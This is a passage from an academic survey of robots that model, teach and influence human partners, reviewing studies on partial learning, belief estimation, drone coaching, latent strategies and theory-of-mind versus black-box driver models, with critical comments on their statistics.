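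The group has also applied the model to a robot arm that a user steers with a joystick. The arm first moves straight ahead between two bottles while the robot checks whether the user keeps pushing towards the one it rates as worse. Nikolaidis and colleagues report in their overview that a robot that ignored the user performed best by definition but lost the user's trust. The adaptive robot performed better than one that only followed the user, and received comparable trust ratings.

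### Learning only what the robot has shown

A person in the bounded-memory model either adopts the robot's whole plan or changes nothing, but people often learn something narrower. If a robot knocks a bin off a table while reaching for a bottle, its partner will probably move the bin next time, but she won't have learned whether the robot can lift a heavier bottle.

Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues model this case in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*. The robot chooses an action, and the person chooses her best response based on what she believes the payoffs to be, though she may be wrong. After the round she learns, with probability α, the true payoffs for the action the robot just took, but nothing about its other actions. Unlike the driver in the merging example, whose reward function stayed fixed, this person responds better as she discovers what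 the robot can do.

In their experiment, a person and a robot cleared a table. The person could put two cups in a blue bin, move the bins and empty a bottle of water. The robot could do nothing, pick up the nearer bottle, or try to pick up both. It didn't know where one of the bins was, so reaching for the nearer bottle could knock the blue bin off the table. It also couldn't lift the farther bottle unless somebody had emptied it. The payoff was the number of objects that ended up in the bins:

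| Robot's action | Person clears cups | Person also moves bin | Person also moves bin and empties bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pick up the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A newcomer has no reason to do more than clear the cups. The researchers set α at 0.9 and the number of rounds at three. If the robot tries to pick up both bottles every time, it earns 0 in the first round and, on average, 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 in the second and 0.99 × 4 = 3.96 in the third, or 7.56 in total. Doing nothing for three rounds earns 6, and picking up the nearer bottle each time earns 6.78. The robot's best policy is therefore to attempt a lift that will fail in the first round, so that the person sees why she should empty the bottle.

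Nikolaidis and colleagues compared this robot with one whose model assumed that a person could learn everything from a single failure. Under that model, the second robot's best plan is to pick up the nearer bottle first, which earns 1, and then go for both bottles, for a predicted total of 8.56. But if people learn only from what they have seen, they learn from the first round to move the bin but not to empty the bottle. The second round then earns 0, and the expected total is 4.6.

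In an experiment with 60 participants from a university campus, robots using the partial-learning model earned 42% more when they had to infer what people had learned, and 52% more when the experimenter asked people after each round what they would do next. The effect of the model was significant (F(1,56) = 18.58, p < 0.001). Both gains were smaller than the 64% predicted by the calculation above, partly because some people emptied the bottle without having seen the robot fail. Two of them, working with the robot that overestimated learning, said there had been time to do it. The assumed learning rate was also too high. In the group for which the researchers report this figure, 73% had learned to empty the bottle by the second round, rather than the assumed 90%, though everybody had learned by the third.

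Even 73% may be too high for other settings. When the lift failed, the experimenter told participants that the motors had exceeded their torque limits and briefly explained how torque depends on distance and force. People who see a robot freeze without an explanation may draw other conclusions.

Nikolaidis and colleagues also proved that a simple rule is optimal when the robot can tell what the person has learned. Once the person has learned the rewards for some action, the robot should stay with the best action she understands until the end. A lesson helps in all the remaining rounds, so one worth giving in round 5 would have been more useful in round 4. The policy is quick to compute, since the computing time grows in proportion to the number of actions times the number of rounds. When the robot can't tell what the person has learned, it has to track three possibilities for each action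 (not yet shown, shown but perhaps not learned, and learned), so the number of states grows exponentially with the number of actions.

### The person's beliefs as a moving state

Both of these models rely on a designer to specify what people learn and how fast. Tian and colleagues instead estimate the learning process from recordings of people getting used to a robot. They represent whatever the person is unsure about as a list of numbers, θ, called her *internal model*. For somebody steering a robot arm, θ might contain her estimates of how far the arm moves for a given command and how strongly it drifts to one side. It could also describe her goal or preferences, if experience can change them.

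At each moment the person is noisily rational, but the value Q(x, u; θ) that she assigns to command u in state x depends on what she currently believes. What she sees next then changes her beliefs:

θ_{t+1} = f(θ_0, everything she has seen and done up to then).

The function f describes how the person learns, and Tian and colleagues try to find it much as an engineer would find the equations of motion of an unfamiliar machine. They do not assume that people follow Bayes' rule, because psychologists have found many ways in which people depart from it.

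We can't observe θ directly, but we can estimate it from a person's commands. Suppose someone wants to move an arm by one unit in a single step and doesn't mind the effort. If she gives a command of 2, she believes that each unit of command moves the arm by 0.5. But the arm really moves by 0.4 per unit, so it stops at 0.8. If she responds to this shortfall with a command of 2.5 on her next attempt at the same distance, she now believes the true figure of 0.4.

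Real recordings are noisier and involve many steps, so the method searches for the learning law f and the starting beliefs θ_0 that make the recorded commands most probable. It maximises the sum of log P(u_t | x_t; θ_t) over all recorded steps, where f generates each θ_t from the one before. This resembles inverse reinforcement learning, except that the beliefs being estimated change over time.

The exact problem is intractable because θ changes over time. Each change gives the person a new best policy, so the computer would have to solve a new reinforcement learning problem for each step of each recording. To improve f by following a gradient, it would also have to compute how the solution changes with θ.

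Tian and colleagues get around this with a *linear-quadratic approximation*, which is standard in control engineering. They assume the person thinks that the next state depends linearly on the present state and her command, x′ = Ax + Bu, and that she dislikes effort and distance from her goal in proportion to the square of each. For problems of this form, a matrix equation called the Riccati equation gives the value of every state, and the best command is a matrix times the current state. Because Q is quadratic in u, the exponential of Q is a bell curve around the best command, so the computer can calculate the probability of any command without a search. Earlier work had found formulas for how the solution of the Riccati equation changes with A and B, and these formulas provide the gradient.

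Tian and colleagues represent f, the person's learning law, with a *transformer*, a neural network for sequences. At each step it receives the state, the person's command and the resulting state, and outputs an estimate of what the person now believes. In the arm experiments, this estimate consisted of four numbers. A transformer can represent many ways of learning, but it needs plenty of data, and the fitted law applies only to the task that produced the data. Another approach is to compress the partner's recent behaviour into a latent strategy, a short vector whose entries have no fixed meaning. Tian and colleagues prefer explicit beliefs because a robot can correct a mistaken belief only if its model represents that belief.

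Once the method has estimated f, the robot plans over the state (x, θ), which combines the physical state x with the person's beliefs θ. The transition function updates x using the laws of physics and θ using the learned f. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains in a simulator that uses this transition function. The planner can teach the person if doing so earns reward, just as it can move the arm.

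### What the simulated people learned

The first tests used simulated people, because their true beliefs are known. Some adjusted their estimates a little after every observation, and others only when an observation surprised them enough. They steered either a small lunar lander or a robot arm with a faulty motor. In each case, the lander or arm carried out an equal blend of the person's command and the robot's, and the method learned from 50 recordings.

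The fitted model's predictions of people's beliefs improved during training, and a robot that planned with it corrected those beliefs nearly as fast as a robot that had the true learning law. Both robots corrected them much faster than leaving the person alone or perturbing her commands at random did. In three of the four combinations, the robot stopped intervening once the person understood the machine. With the arm and the less responsive learner, it had to keep intervening because that learner no longer learned from small errors.

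In other simulations, teaching was not part of the robot's objective. A person wanted to put an object in one of three trays but hadn't noticed that only one had enough room. The robot was rewarded for getting the object into the right tray while interfering as little as possible. A robot whose model allowed for people changing their minds pushed hard early on and helped less later. A robot whose model treated the person's goal as fixed pushed too weakly to change it, and eventually carried out the person's commands. The results were similar when a person preferred an unreliable way of reaching for a cup. These simulations assume that the robot's goal is the right one. That is harmless when the question is whether an object fits in a tray, but it becomes an ethical problem when the robot may be wrong about what somebody should want.

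The simulated people had quadratic rewards and acted on their beliefs just as the fitting method assumes, so the good results were partly to be expected. The simulations show that the method can recover a learning law when its assumptions hold.

### Teaching real people to steer an arm

Tian and colleagues recruited 12 people to provide data for fitting the model and another 10 to test the robot. Participants steered a seven-jointed robot arm around four targets in a diamond pattern by pointing an index finger in front of a webcam. Software made the arm drift in one of two directions. Each of the 10 testers handled one drift direction with an actively teaching robot and the other alone, in a balanced order. They made three attempts of about a minute in each condition.

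The measure was how far participants' own commands were from the best commands for the arm's true behaviour, and they were significantly closer with the teaching robot (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). The robot exaggerated the drift at first, so participants noticed it sooner, and they later followed the diamond more closely than those learning alone. The exaggeration temporarily gives people inaccurate evidence to bring them to a more accurate belief. This works only if the robot stops exaggerating at the right time, so it needs a model of how quickly people learn.

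Participants did not rate their own performance (p = 0.689) or their understanding of the arm (p = 0.299) significantly higher after being taught. Tian and colleagues suggest that about a minute with each version was too short for people to feel a difference.

The small, narrow sample limits what these results show. All 22 people came from a campus community, were aged 18 to 34 and had technical backgrounds, and only three were women. Such people may quickly guess that an arm has a constant drift and correct for it, and the fitted model describes how they learn on average. It might predict poorly for an older patient using an assistive arm, who may learn more slowly or find the exaggeration alarming. Ten testers are also too few to show whether the teaching helped nearly everyone or mainly a few.

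The fitting conditions also differed from the test conditions. The 12 people who supplied the data steered the arm without help, so their recordings don't show how people react when a robot exaggerates an error. In the simulations, the researchers had randomised the robot's actions to cover such cases. The model also assumes that the person ignores the robot's guidance when choosing a command. But someone who realises that the robot is pushing may blame the drift on the robot and learn less about the arm.

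Tian and colleagues also point out that if people depart from noisy rationality in a systematic way, for example by planning only a moment ahead, the transformer's estimate of their beliefs will shift to compensate. The robot would then correct mistakes that people had not made.

### A coach that lets people fail

A person who understands a machine correctly may still lack the skill to use it well. In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) model how a person's skill grows and use the model to train an AI coach for drone racing. They are concerned that a copilot that prevents every crash also prevents people from learning to avoid crashes themselves.

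The coach blends the learner's commands with those of an expert policy that already races well. It sets the mix separately for roll and yaw and can change it from moment to moment. The mix can range from the expert flying the drone alone to the learner flying it alone.

A simulated learner has a skill level between 0 and 1. Noisy rationality turns this into behaviour, with an unskilled learner choosing almost at random and a skilled one staying close to the best action. Skill then changes by chance after each success or failure, in a scheme that the researchers liken to the adaptability model of Nikolaidis and colleagues. If the learner succeeds with probability p, improves with probability s after a success, and improves with probability f after a failure, the chance of improving is

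p × s + (1 − p) × f.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a beginner has s = 0.3 and f = 0.05. Help that raises the success rate from 50% to 90% raises the chance of improving from 17.5% to 27.5%, so the coach should help. If a better pilot has s = 0.1 and f = 0.3, the same help lowers the chance of improving from 20% to 12%, so the coach should help less.

The coach's tendency to withdraw therefore depends on assumptions about how much people at different skill levels learn from success and failure. Wang and colleagues chose curves in which beginners gain most from success and skilled learners gain more from failure, then varied the curves at random during training so that the coach would suit different people. Tian and colleagues estimated their learning law from learners' records, but Wang and colleagues didn't estimate their curves this way, so Wang's study tests the coach as a whole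 and can't show that the assumed pattern of learning is right.

The experiment had 33 participants, almost all with little or no experience of flying drones, in three groups of 11. They flew a simulated drone through 12 gates arranged in a figure of eight, controlling only the steering. Everybody flew two laps alone, then 15 laps with assistance over about 40 minutes, then two more alone. One comparison group had a coach that reduced its help on a fixed schedule. The other had a copilot that intervened only as much as needed to fly safely and complete the course.

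| Coach | Change in lap time | Fewer failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-modelling coach | −27.9% (p = 0.005) | 3.52 (p < 0.001) |
| Fixed schedule | −11.3% (p = 0.21) | 2.00 (p = 0.027) |
| Minimal intervention | −6.2% (p = 0.62) | 1.11 (p = 0.38) |

These p-values compare each group with its own earlier performance. When Wang and colleagues compared the groups with each other, the differences favoured the new coach and were fairly large, but none was statistically significant (p-values between 0.09 and 0.16). The paper's abstract nevertheless describes significant gains over the other coaches. With 11 people per group, the study could not reliably distinguish a real advantage of this size from chance. No group practised without a coach, so part of the 27.9% may come from 15 laps of practice and from the spoken hints and on-screen cues that all three groups received.

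### What the arm and the coach maximise

The teaching arm and the drone coach both accept worse performance now in return for a more capable person later, but they pursue different quantities. The arm's reward at each step is

−‖θ − θ*‖² − ‖u − u_H‖²,

where θ* is the truth about the arm, u_H is the person's command and u is the command that the arm carries out. The first term penalises the person's false beliefs, and the second penalises any departure from what she asked for. Once her beliefs are right, the robot can only lose by interfering, so it stops.

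Wang and colleagues want the coach to maximise the *value of independence*, the total reward the learner would earn if the coach withdrew permanently at that moment. Calculating this during training takes a lot of computation because it concerns flights that don't take place, so they instead reward the coach for each rise in the simulated learner's skill. They prove that a coach that makes improvement more likely at every skill level also does better on the original goal, averaged over starting positions. The proof assumes that skill never falls, but it can fall in the training simulator, and loss of skill through overreliance is one of the dangers that prompted the work.

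The two rewards also lead to different kinds of teaching. The arm's model represents the particular mistake a person is making, such as underestimating a drift to the left, so the robot can exaggerate that drift. The coach has only an estimate of the person's skill at each gate. It can detect that someone is slow there but not why, and it can only move the controls towards the expert's choice or leave them alone. But it can teach a skill that nobody knows how to describe as a short list of beliefs. Its reward does not penalise interfering, so it withdraws only where its model predicts that the learner will improve more without help.

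Each robot also needs an estimate of the quantity it is meant to improve. The coach infers skill from how quickly the learner passes each gate. Times recorded with the expert's help would overstate that skill, so the learner flies one lap alone after every three coached laps. Tian and colleagues judged their participants by commands given while the robot was still teaching, so they did not measure how well people steer the arm after the teaching stops.

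## Learning a compact summary of the partner's strategy

Tian and colleagues could model what people believed about a robot arm because they had introduced the arm's drift themselves and knew which numbers people were getting wrong. In many tasks, nobody could list those numbers. An air-hockey player who keeps changing her aim may be reacting to the goalkeeper's last save, following a hunch, or favouring the shots she hits well. A robot goalkeeper doesn't need to know the reason, as long as it can predict where she will shoot.

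A designer can have the robot learn a *latent strategy*, a short vector that summarises the partner's recent behaviour, instead of a list of beliefs. The approach suits cases where the robot and partner interact many times, the partner's behaviour follows some pattern, and the robot observes little of the partner beyond how the partner affects the robot's own results.

### Predicting the next round from the last one

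*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) divides the interaction between a robot and its partner into rounds. The partner keeps one strategy, z_i, throughout round i, then may change it in response to what happened in that round. The robot never observes z_i. It has only its own experience of the round, τ_i, which consists of the states it passed through, its actions and its rewards.

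A neural network called the encoder takes the experience from the last round and outputs eight numbers, which serve as a prediction of the partner's strategy in the coming round:

z_i = E(τ_{i−1}).

Nobody can supply the correct eight numbers, so a second network, the decoder, provides the training signal. It receives z_i along with the robot's state s_t and action a_t at each step of round i, and has to predict the next state and the reward r_t. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

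Σ log p(s_{t+1}, r_t | s_t, a_t, z_i),

summed over all the recorded steps. Suppose the striker always aims away from the robot's last block. The decoder can predict the reward for guarding the left side only if the eight numbers carry information about her aim, so the encoder learns to extract that information from the previous round.

The robot's policy, π(a | s, z_i), takes the vector as an extra input. A standard model-free algorithm trains the policy while the encoder and decoder are still learning. The human model affects the robot's choices only through the vector. The robot never simulates its partner, whereas Sadigh's car predicted the driver's response to each plan it considered.

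### Why the robot starts to steer its partner

The policy is trained to maximise

Σ_i γ^i × (expected total reward in round i).

This formula has no explicit term for influence, but the robot's behaviour in round i is part of τ_i, which affects the partner's next strategy and therefore the robot's reward in round i + 1. Reinforcement learning favours actions that raise the total reward, so it can favour an action that earns slightly less reward now but moves the partner to a strategy that suits the robot better.

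In Xie and colleagues' simplest simulation, the robot chased a hidden target around a circle. After each round, the target moved 0.2 radians clockwise if the robot finished inside the circle, and the same distance anticlockwise if it finished outside. The robot started each round off-centre, so some positions on the circle were closer than others. A version trained only for the current round went straight to the target every time. The full version learned to stop short or overshoot, which kept the target moving back and forth near the robot's starting point.

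Suppose, with invented numbers, that overshooting adds a penalty of 0.3 now but keeps the target where the next round's penalty will be 1, while stopping exactly on the target lets it move to where the next round's penalty will be 3. If the robot looks one round ahead, overshooting lowers the next round's discounted penalty by 2γ, so it is worthwhile if γ is above 0.15. A robot that ignores future rounds has γ = 0 and never overshoots.

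The other simulations, where all the partner's strategies were equally good for the robot, support this explanation. The full version performed no differently there from the one trained for the current round. So even a robot that accurately models how its partner changes may have no reason to steer that partner.

The team then had two robot arms play air hockey. The goalkeeper that learned a latent strategy blocked 91% of the last 100 shots, against 44% for one trained by the same algorithm without a latent strategy and 18% for one that moved randomly. The goalkeeper also earned a bonus for blocks on the left. The striker was programmed to change its aim every time, so it could shoot left in at most half the rounds. It shot left in 41% of rounds, compared with about a third when the goalkeeper was trained only for the current round.

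The only human participant was an expert who took 40 shots at each robot goalkeeper and, like the programmed striker, aimed away from the last block. The robot with a latent-strategy model blocked 29 shots, and the robot without one blocked 18. However, the latent-strategy robot in this test was the version trained for the current round only. Xie and colleagues had planned to test the full version on people but found it too brittle, because it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle and failed when human shots were imperfect. Their study therefore shows that the robot can influence programmed partners and that it better anticipated one human player.

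### A partner who keeps shifting

If a partner changes strategy constantly, the robot may never see enough of any one strategy to learn a good reply. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, reward the robot for getting its partner to settle. They compare this to beach volleyball, where two players may both hesitate over a ball that falls between them. If one clearly steps back, the other knows to take it. The robot's reward becomes

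R_total = (1 − β) × R_task + β × R_stable,

where R_stable is minus the distance between the partner's predicted strategies in consecutive rounds, and β sets how much stability counts. Distances between continuous vectors gave a noisy reward in some tasks. In most simulations the team therefore sorted strategies into discrete groups, and R_stable was −1 if the group changed and 0 if it did not.

In a simulated driving task, the other car would take the right-hand lane next time if the robot had moved left early enough. Otherwise, it would cut into the lane the robot had last used to pass. Only the robot with the stability reward learned to avoid every collision. In a communication game, the robot had to make a detour to stop its partner from changing the meaning of its messages. With the original method, the robot discovered the detour after about 1,250 rounds but stopped making it because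 the detour lowered the immediate reward. With the stability reward, the robot learned the detour after about 250 rounds and kept making it.

This fix makes influence an explicit objective by rewarding the robot for keeping its partner to one strategy, even if the partner would do better to change. The robot also does worse at the task if the strategies it can stabilise are less effective than the ones it can't. Wang and colleagues tested only simulated partners with fixed rules, and people's strategies may be much harder to stabilise.

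### People who react differently

Both methods assume every partner changes strategy by the same rule. But if a robot pushes a purple block towards two builders, one may use it as the base of a tower and the other may save it for the top. *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) gives the encoder several past rounds instead of one, so that it can infer which kind of builder the robot is working with. When a new person arrives, the robot keeps its policy fixed and retrains only the encoder and decoder. It then predicts the reward for a sample of movements it made with earlier partners, and carries out the one with the highest predicted reward. This saves time because the robot doesn't have to relearn how to push blocks.

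In a test of the method, 18 people each built 35 towers with a robot arm. The robot slid four coloured blocks various distances across a table, and the person stacked them. The robot was rewarded if the blocks ended up in a particular order, which the participants never learned. Half the participants worked with the new method and half with the stability method. Over the last five towers, the new method earned significantly more reward (F(1,88) = 72.06, p < 0.001). It had learned to space the blocks so that people picked them up in a useful order. The stability method often left all four at about the same distance, and people then stacked them more or less at random.

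The robot influenced real people, but under favourable conditions. The researchers feared that everyone would build from the bottom up, so they told participants which rule to follow: top down, middle out, or ends in. The robot had practised with simulated versions of the first two. Participants also had no stake in the order of the blocks, and they could presumably have built the tower on the first try if the robot could have told them the order it needed. The 88 degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis counted five towers from each of 18 people as 90 separate observations. Towers by the same person tend to be alike, so the p-value probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

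### When the rule of change also varies

One person may also change how she reacts, for example by cooperating for a while and then trying to outwit the robot. Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, use one vector for the current strategy, z, and another for the rule by which it changes, p:

z_{i+1} = φ(p, z_i, τ_i).

In a game of tag, z might represent where the person is hiding, and p whether she tends to move away from the robot's last position or keep circling in one direction. A network infers p from the sequence of recent strategies. The policy receives both vectors and a measure of the uncertainty in their estimates, so the robot can choose a cautious action when it can't predict what the person will do.

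In the first of two user studies, 22 people played tag on a screen, hiding on a circle while a virtual robot tried to reach them. The robot started with no training and played 15,000 rounds with each method, without resetting between people. It caught people 37% more often with the new method than with the original (p < 0.001).

Parekh and Losey also tested whether the robot influenced where people hid. The robot started in the upper half of the circle, so it benefited when people hid there. People who ignored the robot would hide there about half the time. In the last 1,000 rounds, people hid in the upper half significantly more often with the new method than with the original one (p < 0.001). But if the 22 participants played equal shares of the 15,000 rounds, each played about 680 with each method, so the last 1,000 came from only two people. The result shows that the robot could influence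 someone who played for a very long time, but it is weak evidence that the robot can influence people in general.

The second study had 11 participants, all men, who chose coloured blocks while a robot arm tried to match each choice. The robot had first practised for 10,000 rounds with simulated partners that copied, avoided or ignored it. Over 30 rounds with each method, the robot matched more choices with the new method for 10 of the 11 people. With the original method, it hedged by reaching for the middle block in 86.7% of rounds, though people picked that block in only 33.6%. The researchers had asked participants to keep to a consistent pattern, which makes prediction easier.

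A theorem in the same work bounds how much worse the robot may do with new people than with those it has met. Costs run from 0 to 1, and at a confidence level of 1 − δ the theorem adds

√[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

to the average cost measured with N partners. KL is a non-negative term for how far the learned vectors depart from a standard bell curve. Even if KL is zero, the addition at 95% confidence is about 0.34 for 22 partners and about 0.06 for 1,000. The guarantee is therefore weak at the scale of a user study. It also holds only if the new partners come from the same population as the old ones, which is doubtful when a robot moves from students in a laboratory to workers in a factory.

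### Learning influence from recordings of people

All these robots learned by trial and error, either with programmed partners or with people who had to tolerate an untrained robot. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) instead trained an agent entirely on recordings of people playing a simplified version of Overcooked together. In this cooperative game, two cooks put onions or tomatoes in pots, plate the soup and deliver it.

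*Offline* reinforcement learning trains on a fixed set of recordings without trying out its own policy. The main risk is that it will overestimate the value of an action that nobody took, since no experience corrects the mistake. Hong and colleagues used conservative Q-learning, which lowers its value estimates for actions that are rare or absent in the data.

In the first experiment, the agent had no latent strategy. The data consisted of 20 ordinary games and 5 in which one player, without the other knowing, earned a small reward for moving ingredients to counters. Each game lasted 1,200 steps. The researchers then rescored the recordings for two new tasks. One doubled the reward for soups that the agent's human partner delivered, and the other doubled it for soups made only of tomatoes.

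Ten people tested the agents in 30 games of 400 steps for each combination of method and kitchen layout. The offline agent scored higher on average than both the agents that imitated the recorded players and an agent trained with a simulated population of partners. In the delivery task, it put a plate on a counter near the person and went to fetch ingredients for the next soup. In one game, the person dropped an onion, took the plate and served the soup. This divided the work better because the person stood closer to the delivery point.

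Nobody in the recordings had passed a plate like this, but the separate steps did appear. In some games, players picked up a plate by mistake and left it on a counter. In others, a player picked up a plate that happened to be close by. Reinforcement learning can combine these steps because it values an action partly by the state it leads to. If a plate near the partner often leads to a delivery, putting a plate there becomes valuable.

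### Blocking the way to the onions

The second experiment added a latent strategy, because an agent that tries to redirect its partner also has to notice when it has succeeded. Xie's robot updated its vector only between rounds, but this agent updates it during a game. An encoder f takes a short history h of recent steps and gives a probability distribution over the vector z. Training maximises

E[log d(s′ | s, a, z)] − E[KL(f(z | h) ‖ p₀(z))].

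The first term rewards the decoder, d, for predicting the next state s′. The second penalises the encoder for departing from p₀, its own estimate from the previous step, so the vector doesn't change sharply without good evidence. In practice, the team simplified the decoder to predict only which of six actions the partner would take next. The vector again had eight entries.

For each of two new layouts, Hong and colleagues recorded 20 games in which tomato soups earned double. One player knew about the bonus, and the other knew only that some information was missing. The agent then learned to stand between its partner and the onions, and to return to its own work once the partner seemed to be heading for the tomatoes. This is weaker evidence that the agent invented its strategy than the plate-passing was, because the informed players had a reason to redirect their partners and may have blocked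 them in the recorded games.

The same ten people played with these agents. The agent with a latent strategy scored higher on average than an agent that received the same history without a separate encoder, and much higher than agents that saw only the present state. It also beat an offline version of Xie's method.

The agent's advantage with people depended on having a partner whose behaviour could vary, not on doing its own share of the cooking task better. The team tested this by pairing every agent with a scripted partner that always went for the onions, whatever the agent did. All the agents then scored about the same.

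This control does not separate influence from accommodation. An agent that predicts its partner's behaviour well may get in the way less or choose a more useful job, without changing what the partner intends to do. That skill would also help little with a partner who only ever does one thing. Hong and colleagues report that rewards were much higher in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, which they attribute to people changing their behaviour. But the first steps include the wait for the first soup to cook, and people may simply improve with practice. The recorded games in which people turned to the tomatoes are more direct evidence of influence, though a 400-step game can't show whether they would still choose tomatoes the next day with a different partner.

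### Later work on changing partners

Recent successors deal mainly with partners who change during or between encounters. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, group the learned vectors into clusters, each representing a type of partner. During a game, the agent compares the partner's actions with what each type would probably have done and gives more weight to the types that match well. At every step, it also redistributes a small share of the total weight equally among all types.

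An agent that tracks the probability of each partner type can adapt faster to a change of tactics if it redistributes a little of that probability among the types at each step. Suppose there are two types, and each observed action is twice as likely under one as under the other. After 20 actions that favour the first type, the odds against the second are about a million to one, and it takes 20 actions that favour the second to make the odds even. If the agent redistributes 2% of the probability at each step, six such actions are enough to make the second type more likely.

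Li's team recruited 119 people online for a harder version of Overcooked, with order deadlines and food that can burn. Each person played three four-minute rounds with different agents. Teams with the new agent scored significantly higher than teams with either alternative (overall F(2,166) = 5.76, p = 0.003). People also rated the new agent more fluent and trustworthy than an agent trained to respond well to a population of partners. In simulations, however, that simpler agent did better than the new one in a kitchen with a rigid division of labour. The sample is much larger than in the earlier studies, but the study concerns adapting to people, and Li and colleagues leave influencing them to future work.

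Influence may also wear off if people change how they react. In simulations from *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), a robot with a learned latent strategy failed to keep a simulated person at the intended position on the circle, and in a driving task it collided more often than a robot that used the paper's framework. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) builds on that framework for lane changes. It separates a driver's fast-changing strategy from her slow-changing beliefs and weighs the robot's influence against her trust.

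### Eight numbers without labels

The entries of a latent strategy have no readable meaning because training only requires the decoder to predict well from them. An engineer could mix the eight numbers in any reversible way, adjust the decoder and policy to match, and get a robot that behaves exactly as before. So we have no reason to expect any single entry to stand for "wants onions" or "dislikes being blocked".

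Suppose a cook heads for the onions, finds the robot in her way twice, and goes to the tomatoes instead. She may have chosen onion soup deliberately, she may not have known about the bonus, or she may give way to anyone who blocks her. Her vector could encode a goal, a mistake or a weakness, and the robot will respond the same way to all three if they produce the same moves. But a cook who doesn't know about the bonus needs to be told about it, and one who gives way too easily may need protection from this kind of robot.

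The vector may also leave out things that matter to the person. In both of Parekh and Losey's robots, the decoder predicts only the robot's own rewards. If a person finds the robot irritating but behaves as before, her irritation doesn't affect those rewards, so representing it in the vector wouldn't improve the decoder's predictions.

Engineers can still test such a system from outside by feeding the policy different vectors and watching what the robot does, or by sorting the vectors into clusters and looking at how the people in each cluster behave. Both methods describe behaviour without explaining it.

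## Collecting interaction data and choosing the kind of model

The choice of data and the choice of model depend on each other. Hong, Levine and Dragan's cooking agent could learn to pass plates because some of the recorded players had left plates on counters. When recordings lack the behaviour that matters, a designer can have the agent try it on people, or build into the human model an assumption strong enough to predict the response without that data.

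A *theory-of-mind model* assumes that the person pursues a reward function, so the data are needed only to identify which one. A *black-box model* makes no assumption about goals and fits a general function, usually a neural network, from the situation to the person's action. A theory-of-mind model has fewer unknowns, so it can be fitted with less data. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) estimated three biases in a simulated driver's attention from 80 trajectories, or about 12 minutes of driving.

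A drawback of theory-of-mind models is that they simplify how people behave. In *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference*, Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2025) assume that a person picks the best action with some fixed probability and otherwise chooses at random. With five actions and a 20% chance of choosing at random, she takes the best action 84% of the time and each of the others 4%, so a slight detour is as likely as walking into a wall. The modelled person also plans as if she were working alone, and the agent changes her behaviour only by finishing one of her subtasks before she does. Such a model can therefore leave out most of a person's response to the agent.

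Some models fall between the two. *Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) keeps a standard formula for how drivers speed up and slow down, but uses a neural network to set the formula's parameters from the road layout and two seconds of traffic.

### One merge, five learners

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compares the two kinds of model on a merging task. A robot car starts in the middle lane of a three-lane road. Two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, and a simulated driver is behind the robot in the middle or left lane. The robot does best by moving left in front of her, because she will make room. Waiting for her to pass is safe but slows the robot's progress.

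The simulated driver plans five steps ahead. Its objectives are to keep away from the other car, stay in the middle of a lane and on the road, move forward, and avoid harsh steering or acceleration. As in Sadigh's planner, it has access to the robot's current plan and computes its best response to that plan.

| Learner | Interaction data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | Recordings of the driver near a car at constant speed | Merged ahead, with the least data |
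| Black box, off-policy | The same kind of recordings | Did not improve |
| Black box, on-policy | Data gathered while the robot used its latest model | Did not improve |
| Black box, idealised | On-policy data plus data from the best possible policy | Matched theory of mind with about ten times the data |
| Model-free | Trial and error | Needed several orders of magnitude more data and never matched it |

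Before any of this, the researchers had trained both kinds of human model on recordings of the driver alone on the road. The two made very similar predictions, but those predictions changed differently with the robot's plan. The theory-of-mind model included the driver's dislike of collisions, so if the planner moved the robot's path closer to her, the model predicted that she would slow down. The neural network's training data had no examples of another car affecting her, so its predictions barely changed with the robot's plan (du_H*/du_R in Sadigh's gradient was close to zero). The planner therefore calculated no benefit from moving over.

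The off-policy recordings didn't correct this, because a car at constant speed affects a driver only mildly. On-policy data didn't correct it either. The network predicted that the driver would keep going, so in each new batch of data the robot let her pass and never tried the merge that would have shown her making room.

The idealised learner avoided this problem only because the researchers could compute the best policy from the simulated driver itself, which nobody can do with a real driver. Swamy and colleagues suggest that recordings of people merging in front of each other might sometimes be a substitute.

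The theory-of-mind learner also had an advantage, because its assumptions about what the driver cared about and how she planned matched the simulator exactly. The researchers acknowledge that if they had initialised it differently and the recordings had contained no influence, it would have resembled the black-box learners, and perhaps even on-policy data would not have helped. Off-policy data were enough because the designers had already built in the missing fact that drivers slow down to avoid hitting things.

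### Eight drivers who break the assumptions

Swamy and colleagues then altered the simulated driver in eight ways. The first driver couldn't see cars in her blind spots, the second swerved as soon as the robot angled towards her lane, and the third planned only one step ahead. The fourth was more comfortable with a car beside her than with one in her own lane. The fifth could steer and accelerate only half as hard as the original driver, and the sixth disliked having a car in her blind spot. The seventh had the same weak controls as the fifth and also stopped suddenly when another car came within two car lengths behind her. The eighth was aggressive and tried to stay in front of the robot.

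The theory-of-mind learner did better at first in every case. With enough of the idealised data, the black-box learner matched it in most cases but didn't surpass it. This surprised the researchers, since a flexible model should eventually predict an unusual driver better than a model with the wrong assumptions.

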